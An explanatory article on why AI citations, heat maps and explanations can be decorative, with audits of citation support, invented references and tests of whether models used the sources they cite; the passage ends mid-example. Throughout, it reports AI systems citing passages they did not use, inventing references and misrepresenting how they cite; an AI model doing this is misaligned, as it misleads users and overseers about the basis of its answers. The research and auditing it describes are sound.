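# Decorative Evidence in AI Outputs and Why People Over-Trust It

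## What decorative evidence is, and two ways evidence can be inert

Decorative evidence is material that an AI system presents as grounds for an answer but that had no causal part in producing it. AI products routinely show apparent grounds beside their answers, such as numbered citations, a highlighted passage, a heat map over a scan, or some sentences of reasoning. Each of these is called a display, whether or not the model used what the display points to. People rely on displays when deciding whether to believe an answer, especially if they cannot judge the answer itself. Displays that deserve this reliance usually look the same on the screen as those that do not.

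In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, passages from a search and asked it when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The model correctly gave 1037 as the start, and the passages contained that date. They then replaced 1037 with 1866 throughout the passages and asked again. The model still answered 1037 and still cited passages 1 and 2, which now contained 1866 instead. So a reader of the original answer would have seen a correct date beside real and relevant sources, with no sign that the date had come from the model's parametric memory, the information stored in its weights during training.

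One edit like this is not conclusive. The date 1866 is absurd for the Seljuks, so a model could read the passage, reject the date and answer from memory. Abbas and colleagues did find that models answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the true one. Across six small open models, they estimated that 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. They could not run the full study on the large commercial models that most people use.

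### How citations and saliency maps reach the screen

A retrieval system is a language model that receives documents from a search and answers with references to them. In the most common design, software sends the user's question to a search engine, pastes the best passages into the model's prompt and instructs the model to cite them as it writes. The model produces citation markers as it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next, and nothing in this procedure forces the sentence before a marker to come from the cited passage. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by copying internal activations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question contained the same name. The model's internal state at the answer was not among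 the strongest influences. They conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering, though they did not trace how the model produced the answers.

Other systems add citations after the model has finished its answer, using a second search to find documents that agree with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model reached the answer. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for what a retrieval system does.) Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service that takes a finished answer and a set of reference texts, and returns a support score from 0 to 1 with citations for each claim. In a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, found that 58%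 of the approaches using outside documents retrieve them before writing and 18% after. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, nevertheless recommend adding or verifying citations after drafting as the default in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and law. That is sensible if the aim is to find a source that backs the claim, but it does little to show readers where the claim came from.

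A saliency map marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most to a model's output, such as with a red patch over one lung on a chest X-ray or shading over certain words in a text. A method scores each pixel or word, and software turns the scores into colours. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats the map as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the decision than others, and such a claim can be false. The map also relies on the assumption that the parts contribute independently. If a model reacts to "not" and "good" only in combination, shading single words can't show that properly.

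### Causally inert and uninformative displays

A display is causally inert if the answer would have been the same without the grounds it points to. For a citation, the grounds are the passage, which could have caused the claim, and not the marker, which comes after the claim and so cannot have caused it. Deleting a passage does not always show whether the model used it. If two passages both contain a date, deleting either one changes nothing, even if the model copied the date from one of them. Abbas and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the date in every passage.

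Causal influence also comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading it instead of sorting explanations into faithful and unfaithful. *OmniTrace* (2026) presents a method for tracing a model's output back to parts of its input, and compares the parts it picks with the sources that the model Qwen2.5-Omni cited itself. Hiding the parts picked by the method did 3.1 times as much damage as hiding an equal number of cited parts for audio, 1.7 times as much for documents, and the same amount for video. The model's citations often pointed to something less important than the material that mattered most, which is a milder fault than pointing to something irrelevant.

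A display is uninformative if it appears equally often with right and wrong answers, and informative if it appears or looks convincing more often when the answer is right. These definitions don't depend on what went on inside the model, so either kind of display may or may not reflect it.

Suppose a system answers questions about obscure court cases that its model never saw in training. It searches for a relevant judgment, takes the answer from it and cites it. If the search finds nothing good, the system guesses and leaves the citation off. These citations are causally active because they point to what produced the answer, and informative because the wrong answers mostly lack them. Most readers probably assume that every citation is both.

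A display can be causally active and still uninformative. In another test, Abbas and colleagues planted a false release year for the first iPhone, 1967, in the passages. The model answered June 29, 1967, and correctly cited the passages as its source. A system that always cites what it used will cite good and bad pages alike, so the presence of a citation cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

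People find it hardest to accept that a display can be causally inert but informative. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shows a heat map with every answer. The map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to believe the answers with the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the maps have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A feature of Google's Gemini chatbot comes fairly close to this. An older Google help page describes a button that checks a finished answer against Google Search. It turns a statement green if the search finds similar content, and adds a link that is "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a design case study, treats the colours as a way to express uncertainty. If true statements turn green more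 often than false ones, which seems likely, the colour is useful even though it appears after the answer is finished.

A post-rationalised citation is also causally inert, because the model had already reached the claim by other means. If the source backs the claim, it is also a supporting citation, and the reader can open the source and check. The citation may be uninformative until somebody reads the source, because wrong answers carry citations just as often. For a citation to be faithful, the source must both back the claim and have causally influenced it. Researchers test for that influence by altering the source.

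A display can be accurate and still be both inert and uninformative. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everybody else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everybody passes would be right 94.8% of the time. The model's accuracy figure played no part in any prediction, and it appears beside right and wrong predictions alike. Most importantly, it doesn't show whether the model is fair, yet participants who saw the most material of this kind reported more trust in the model than those who saw the least. Whether a display is informative depends on the question, and a measure of overall accuracy may be irrelevant to whether a model discriminates.

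### How far a display should move a reader

The information in a display has a standard measure, the likelihood ratio:

P(display | right) / P(display | wrong)

The likelihood ratio for a display is the share of right answers that carry it divided by the share of wrong answers that carry it. Multiplying the odds that an answer is right before seeing the display by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

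Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, 800 correctly and 200 incorrectly, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong answers carry citations, the ratio of those two rates is 1. A reader who looks only at answers with citations sees 760 right ones and 190 wrong ones, so 80% are right, the same share as among all the answers.

Now suppose only 50% of the wrong answers carry citations. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9, so the odds rise from 4 to 7.6. The reader sees 760 right answers with citations and 100 wrong ones, so an answer with a citation is right about 88% of the time. In the table, only the share of wrong answers that carry a citation varies.

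| Wrong answers with a citation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right, citation present | Chance of being right, citation missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 1.27 | 84% | 44% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 88% | 29% |
| 25% | 3.8 | 94% | 21% |

As the last column shows, when nearly all right answers have citations, a missing citation lowers the odds that an answer is right much more than a citation raises them. Interfaces tend to draw attention to the citations that are present, which are less informative than the missing ones.

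In the formula, "the display" means whatever the reader reacts to. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, every answer has a heat map, so the presence of a map has a ratio of 1, while a map over content words is a perfect sign of a right answer. A ratio below 1 would mean that the display appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones and should lower a reader's confidence.

The same arithmetic applies to where a claim came from. On Llama-3.1-8B, Abbas and colleagues found citations on 94% of the claims from memory and 98% of the claims from the passages, a ratio of about 1.04. By their counts, the chance that a claim came from the passages is 84.1% before one sees a citation and 84.6% after, so the citation carries almost no information about the origin it is meant to show.

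### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Some systems have an extra component, trained on reasons that humans wrote, that writes reasons for the model's decisions. These reasons will probably be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge has no reason to look further. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

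People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

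### Trust, reliance and their excesses

Trust is a person's stated belief that an answer or a system is credible. Reliance is what the person does with the answer, such as accepting it or changing a decision to match it. The two don't always match. Someone may call a chatbot unreliable and still paste its answer into a report.

Over-reliance means accepting AI answers that are wrong. Over-trust means that a display raises trust by more than its information warrants. In the worked example, a reader whose trust goes from 80% to 88% on seeing a citation is over-trusting if the ratio is 1, and is about right if it is 1.9. Because the same rise can be warranted for one product and not another, a study showing only that citations raise trust does not establish over-trust. Even good calibration does not prevent over-reliance. A reader who correctly believes that 88% of the answers with citations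 are right, and accepts them all, still accepts 100 wrong answers.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It can happen without a display. To find out what a display adds, researchers can include an inert-display arm, in which participants see a display built to carry no information, like a placebo in a drug trial.

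*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trusting a model as believing that it will keep to some contract and accepting the risk that it will not, so a stated belief alone is not trust. The contract can be that the model is accurate or that it treats different groups equally, and trusting it on one does not mean trusting it on the other. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. To test this, one can make the model worse and see whether people trust it less.

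Their example of failure is a polished interface. A developer with a large budget can afford both a good model and a good designer, so polish and quality go together across products. But if somebody damages the model and leaves the interface alone, trust based on the interface doesn't change. Polish may therefore help a buyer choose between products, but it doesn't help anyone notice that one of them has gotten worse. Citations are different as long as wrong answers often lack them, because a worse model would then show fewer citations.

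Unwarranted trust does not always lead to bad outcomes. People can trust a model because of its interface and never be disappointed, if the model happens to be trustworthy. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

### Whether causal inertness matters when the source supports the claim

If a claim is true and the cited source confirms it, the citation seems to have served its purpose, and it is reasonable to ask why it matters how the model reached the claim. Scholars add references to sentences they already believed without being accused of fraud.

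A good part of this is right. Wallat and colleagues use the question of what the capital of Germany is. A model may take "Berlin" from a document that names the capital, or produce it from memory and then find the same document. The citation is identical in both cases, and so is what a reader finds on opening it. The reader keeps a way to check the claim. (If the model instead matches on the word and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife, even that is gone.)

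Abbas and colleagues are harsher, holding that a passage lacks confirmatory power if it did not produce the claim. This seems too strong. A document that agrees with the model's memory is some evidence for the claim, provided that the document could have disagreed and that the reader would have learned of the disagreement. But a system that searches for support for an answer it already has will tend to pass over documents that contradict it, so the reader sees one source that agrees and does not learn how many disagreed.

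When a citation is inert, the reader can't tell where the answer came from. If a hospital replaced its dosing guideline, a retrieval system could keep giving the old dose from memory while citing the new document. As in the Seljuk case, the documents would have changed but the answer and citations would not. The citation was already inert before the change but did no harm then, and nothing on the screen would show when it became harmful. The staff who maintain the system also can't tell whether correcting a document will correct the answer.

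A pharmacist who opens the source will catch the old dose, but van Dort and Heuss, using a question about drug interactions as their example, point out that people who depend on AI for information and lack the expertise to assess the documents have the most to lose from unfaithful citations. Often the citation is all they have to go on. Asking the chatbot whether it used the source does not settle the question, since Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites. The interface may not help either. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes a single side panel for sources and related links, and does not explain how a reader could tell which of them Gemini used for the answer.

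## Checking that a cited source exists and supports the claim

A reader can check whether a cited source exists and supports the claim beside it without access to the model. An auditor can do the same for a sample of answers to estimate how many of a product's citations support their claims. An audit can't show whether the model used the sources, because a post-rationalised citation can pass the same checks as a faithful one. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, lists three questions to ask about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader plans to do. A list of links under an answer often settles only the first question, and sometimes none of them.

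### The steps of an audit

The auditor first collects questions that people ask. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters asked four chatbots 30 questions from their audiences. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.) Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Google's Gemini often credited the broadcaster in its text but linked to another source or to none. The EBU and BBC suspect that the request may have caused this, so some failures might be rarer in ordinary use.

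Next, the auditor splits each answer into claims. "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million" contains two. If a source supports only one of them, an auditor who splits the sentence records one success and one failure, while one who treats it as a single claim records only a failure. This is one reason failure rates from different audits are hard to compare.

It can be hard to tell which claims a citation is meant to support. A citation at the end of a paragraph may belong to the last sentence or to all of them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to every preceding sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, this method may count the earlier sentences as failures. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instructs annotators to look for citations in earlier sentences and in the list at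 the end. It also warns that a research agent's separate notes each have their own numbering, so the same number can refer to different pages.

The auditor then checks whether each source exists and whether it opens, and should record the two results separately, because a real article may sit behind a paywall and a dead link may once have worked. Software can do much of this, but it raises many false alarms. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) used a program to compare the titles of 2.2 million references from computer science papers with bibliographic databases and web search results. The program flagged 2,530 references. Research assistants then searched for these by hand and found that 1,301 were real papers and 490 were websites, blogs or code repositories. Only 739 were invalid, so the program's count would have overstated the number of invalid references more than threefold.

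Finally, the auditor reads the source and labels it as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant to it. A page on the right topic that doesn't address the claim is irrelevant. For example, in the EBU and BBC study, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, yet answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The site should be labeled irrelevant to that claim. The label should depend on the source alone, so even a true claim fails the check if the cited page doesn't mention it.

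### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. Liu, Zhang and Liang applied both measures to early AI search engines in 2023, and later audits use variants of them.

Suppose an answer has 10 claims and 12 citations. Six claims are fully supported. Four of these have one good citation each and two have two, for a total of eight good citations. Of the other four claims, one has no citation, and three have four citations between them, all to pages that are irrelevant or contradict the claim.

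Citation recall = 6 / 10 = 60%

Citation precision = 8 / 12 = 67%

If the developer removed the four bad citations, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. A system that made 10 claims and cited one good source for only one of them would have 100% precision and 10% recall. A developer can therefore easily make a product look good by publishing only one of the two figures.

Neither measure works well when an answer lists links that its text doesn't refer to. Perplexity answered a Norwegian journalist's question about the Myanmar earthquake with a list of 19 links, but referred to only three of them in the text. An auditor who starts from the claims would never look at the other 16.

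Some audits report the share of answers with a problem, rather than the share of claims, which gives much larger numbers. If each claim has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, about 65% of answers with 10 claims will contain at least one that fails. A company and its critic could therefore both be accurate when the company advertises that 90% of claims are supported and the critic reports that most answers contain unsupported claims.

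Recall and precision also don't measure truth, because a page can fully support a claim and still be wrong. Auditors have to grade the answers for truth separately. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade medical answers against criteria that physicians wrote. The answers came from AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results.

### How precise an audit is

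Suppose an auditor checks 200 claim-citation pairs and 30 fail. The failure rate is 15%, with a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. A product with a failure rate of 12% in a similar audit might not be any better.

This calculation treats the 200 pairs as independent, but pairs from the same answer tend to fail together. One bad search can spoil every claim that follows from it. If each answer contributes m pairs, and the correlation between pairs from the same answer is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

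1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 10 pairs from each of 20 answers and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 200 pairs give as much information as about 71 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 7% to 23%. Checking one pair from each of 200 answers is better, if the auditor can generate that many.

The choice of questions causes the same problem. The EBU and BBC study covers 2,709 answers, all responding to the same 30 questions in various languages. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could have given a noticeably different total.

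### Judging support with people, entailment models and language models

People can follow a source's context and argument, but they are slow. Xu and colleagues needed 16 research assistants for about a month just to check whether the sources in their 2,530 flagged references existed. People can also have a stake in the result. The EBU and BBC's judges were journalists assessing how chatbots had used news, including their own employers' work.

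An entailment model is a language model, usually small, trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It takes little enough compute to run on every claim, but it usually compares short passages and can miss support that is spread over a long page. This task is difficult even for larger models. Onweller and colleagues cite AttributionBench, a test of whether a model can tell supported claims from unsupported ones, on which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 score of only 80%. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the two labels, and both misses and false alarms lower it. They also mention a comparison of fact-checking models in which ambiguous human labels substantially changed the ranking, so some of a model's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

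Most large audits now use a general language model that reads the claim and the source and follows written instructions. Wu, Wu and colleagues built such a system for medical answers, SourceCheckup, described in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time. Disagreement in the other 12% of cases can badly distort an audit. Suppose that 15% of citations really fail, and that the model correctly judges 88% of those and 88% of the rest. In every 100 citations, it catches 13.2 of the 15 failures and wrongly fails 10.2 of the other 85, so the audit reports a failure rate of about 23%.

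A larger sample doesn't remove this error. The auditor can correct for it by having people label a random subset of the pairs and estimating how often the judge errs in each direction. In the example, subtracting the 12% false alarm rate from 23.4% and dividing by 0.76 (the 88% of failures the judge catches minus the 12% false alarm rate) gives the true 15%. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, which is enough to find gross mistakes but not to measure its error rates precisely.

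Language models have done much worse at checking whether references exist. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models with web search 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by labeling nearly every reference invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid ones. The test was hard because peer reviewers had already missed the invalid references, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

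Fluent writing can also mislead a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had models judge answers to factual questions, with and without the answering model's reasoning. Only 23% of the answers were right. The small model Qwen3-8B accepted about half of the wrong answers when given the answers alone, and 86% when also given the reasoning. With the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers (8%, down from 29%) but rejected more right ones (44%, up from 9%). Every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written the reasoning.

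To find out what influenced the judges, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning to disrupt its flow. Nearly all judges then rejected more answers, so fluency itself had been making them more likely to accept answers. The experiment tested judgments of whether answers were correct, not whether sources supported them, but it seems prudent to give a judge checking a citation only the claim and the source, without any explanation from the model under test.

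### Audits from 2025

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools for the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. It used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links, and 154 of Grok 3's citations over its 200 queries led to error pages.

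ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, so the tools should sometimes have declined to answer, but those other than Microsoft's Copilot rarely did. The test measured how well the tools could find a known article. It didn't measure how often sources support the claims they are cited for in normal use.

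The EBU and BBC study comes closer to normal use. In May and June 2025, the journalists put their questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Of Gemini's answers, 42% had no direct link to any source, and 54% credited a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to verify. None of the other chatbots credited sources this badly in more than 4% of answers.

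The headline figure in the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) is 45%, the share of chatbot answers with a significant problem of any kind. Missing links alone can put an answer in that group. The share with major accuracy problems was 20%, which is a better guide to how often the chatbots got the news wrong.

In one of the journalists' examples, Perplexity wrote that Tagesschau, a German news programme, "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited Tagesschau page does not. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look thoroughly researched but don't support its claims. Other sources supported the claim but were unsuitable, such as a satirical column that Perplexity used as evidence of French attitudes to Tesla. That citation would count as a success under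 both recall and precision.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises similar results from SourceCheckup for medical answers. Even when the links worked and the models had retrieved documents before writing, the sources did not always fully support the answers.

For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) collected 1,517 references from nine chatbots in July 2025 and rated each from 1 to 4 on several qualities. ChatGPT had the highest average for accuracy (3.25), followed by Claude (3.23) and Gemini (3.19), and Qwen had the lowest (2.27). These ratings don't measure how often the references supported the chatbots' claims. A reference that did not exist received the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance, but Ouyang and Narechania still rated its authority from its stated details. Qwen, last for accuracy, came second for authority.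 Invented articles attributed to respected journals could produce this pattern, and they would mislead a reader who judges sources by their names.

### Audits from 2026

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with citations. Links from the 11 commercial models opened at least 94% of the time, and at least 80% of their citations led to a page on the right topic. But the share of claim-source pairs in which the source supported the claim ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the source supported the claim in only 48% of its pairs.

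These support rates are probably somewhat too low. The method counts one citation for several sentences, and it also scores each pair of claim and source separately, so two sources that each support half of a claim can both fail. The sample may also be smaller than it appears. The study describes 130 queries, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only about 30 of them.

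Support rates fell when models were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls (its searches and page visits) from 2 to 10, its support rate dropped from 79% to 46%, and at 150 calls it was 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80% to 58%. Over the same range, the links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues think that the models lose track of which fact came from which source as they gather more material. Longer reports may also put more citations on each claim, and the pairwise scoring would then penalise them even if the claims were just as well supported.

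Other tests of research agents give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, on a benchmark from which Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions. The tests used different systems and different rules for pairing and judging, and the rules probably account for part of the gap. On another benchmark, built from tasks that people had given to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

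In the largest audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, mostly because the pages didn't mention them. With so many claims, sampling error is tiny, and errors by the judge that checked them matter far more. A judge that wrongly failed one supported claim in ten could produce nearly all of that 11.0% by itself. Xu and Iqbal also found that a source's quality was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim, so even a reputable source has to be read to confirm that it does.

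| Audit | Date | Systems and sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | February 2025 | 8 search tools, 1,600 queries | More than 60% of answers misidentified an article |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 4 chatbots, 2,709 answers | 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems |
| Ouyang and Narechania | July 2025 | 9 chatbots, 1,517 references | Average accuracy ratings from 2.27 to 3.25 out of 4 |
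| Xu and Iqbal | March–April 2026 | Google AI Overviews, 98,020 claims | 11.0% of claims unsupported |
| Onweller and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 14 models writing research reports | 24% to 77% of pairs supported |

### Invented references in published papers

When a language model writes references from memory, it combines likely authors, titles and journals into something that looks right. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of references that did not exist ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Recent references were the least reliable, and 99% of those dated 2025 were invented, compared with 28% of those dated 2000.

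Invalid references are getting into the scientific literature. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025, and found at least one invalid reference in 604 (1.07%). The rate was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Of the 739 invalid references, 603 were untraceable and 136 had errors in details such as the title. Only about one reference in 3,000 was invalid, but most reviewers the team surveyed said they did not check references thoroughly.

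AI isn't responsible for all of these invalid references. A security paper from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, cites a conference paper that does not appear in the conference's proceedings. Another invalid reference appears in 16 different papers, probably because researchers copied it from one another. A 2025 paper that cites "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the *Journal of Software Engineering* looks much more like a model's work. The rise in invalid references in 2025 fits the growing use of AI for writing, but the study can't establish how much of the rise AI caused.

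The true number may be much higher than 739. The program compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references it had passed and found no invalid ones. But that result is still compatible with up to about 0.75% being invalid, which would be more than 16,000 of the 2.2 million references.

### Which failures have declined since models began searching the web

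Dead links and invented references are now less common in products that search the web. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025), a librarian's account of the problem, explains how scholarly search tools can almost eliminate invented references. The database gives every passage an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier when it cites a passage. Ordinary software then checks that the identifier exists and replaces it with the full reference, so the model never produces an author or a title. Even with this check, the cited passage may not support the claim.

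This works best with a fixed collection of documents. The open web contains references to papers that don't exist, and a model can mistake those references for confirmation that the papers are real. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. ChatGPT answered that the paper was real and pointed to a page that only cited it. A search tool also helps little if the model still writes references from memory. In Xu and colleagues' tests, turning on web search had no consistent effect on how many references the models invented.

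It is hard to say how fast chatbot answers have improved, because few groups besides the BBC have repeated an audit. Between the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and its part of the EBU study a few months later, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, though the second round switched to the free versions of the chatbots. People were still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows.

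Citations to real pages that don't support the claim remain common. *BizSage* (2026) compares a new system for business research with several rivals, using 20 literature surveys from each. The new system invented none of its 894 references, while two rivals invented five and two. But about 40% of the real references from one of those two, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields, which a check for invented references would not catch. As dead links disappear, a working link also becomes weaker evidence that the page supports the claim, because nearly every link opens either way.

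## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

1. The search retrieved the document and passed it to the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

An audit of support covers only the second condition, and a post-rationalised citation fails the third.

Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from the definition. If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer, or at least what the model bases it on. Adding irrelevant text to the documents should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. An unfaithful citation might also pass both tests. The answer alone does not always show whether a citation passes the first test, since a model may reject the altered passage and answer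 from memory, as could have happened with the Seljuk date.

### Altering the source

Abbas and colleagues ran the first test on 800 questions per model. As in their Seljuk example, they changed a number in the passages that also appeared in the answer. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it repeated the old one. They excluded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the model gave neither number.

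Small mistakes in altering the passages can distort the result. Abbas and colleagues first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year after they changed the year in its text to 2029. When they changed the titles too, the share of claims from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

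For Qwen2.5-7B, the share also rose with the size of the change, from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. It is arguably reasonable for a model to reject a date that far off, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how often the model ignores its sources.

Within the Qwen family, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest model also objected to the altered passages in about a quarter of cases. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the date might be an error. The leading commercial models are much larger, so they may well remember more and notice more alterations, which would make this test harder to run on them.

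A model can know a fact and still take its answer from the passages it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it kept that number when the passages were altered in only 13% of them. For the 205 claims where it could not, the figure was 3%. Inert citations therefore seem to be concentrated among facts the model already knows. But the test creates a conflict between memory and passages that did not exist in the original answer. If the model follows the altered number, it relies on the passages when the two disagree. In the original answer, where they agreed, either could have produced the number.

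Abbas and colleagues also tested four entailment models on the answers, and none was much better than chance at identifying the claims made from memory. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory will cite a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary answers, but in their experiment the cited passages contained the false date and so contradicted the claims made from memory. A good entailment model should have detected the contradiction, so the result is probably due more to the weakness of these four models.

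People who can load their own documents into a product can run this test without access to the model. They should change a figure by a plausible amount everywhere it appears, including in titles and file names, and ask the same question several times before and after the change.

A narrower test changes only the name of the source. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave open models excerpts from American court decisions and asked them to choose the right legal holding from five options. When they replaced the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice at most 21.7% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on that authority. But the rest of the excerpt was unchanged, and a lawyer could often choose the right holding from that text alone, so a stable answer isn't clearly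 a fault.

### Planting words in another passage

The second test leaves the cited source alone and adds text elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give an example from Qwen2.5-7B:

1. The model receives five passages and the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answers that Heath Ledger does and cites passage 1, from an article on Ledger that supports the claim.
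2. The researchers copy four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. This passage is a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
3. They ask the question again. Passage 1 is still there, unchanged.
4. They find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one, and check whether it now cites passage 4.

The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

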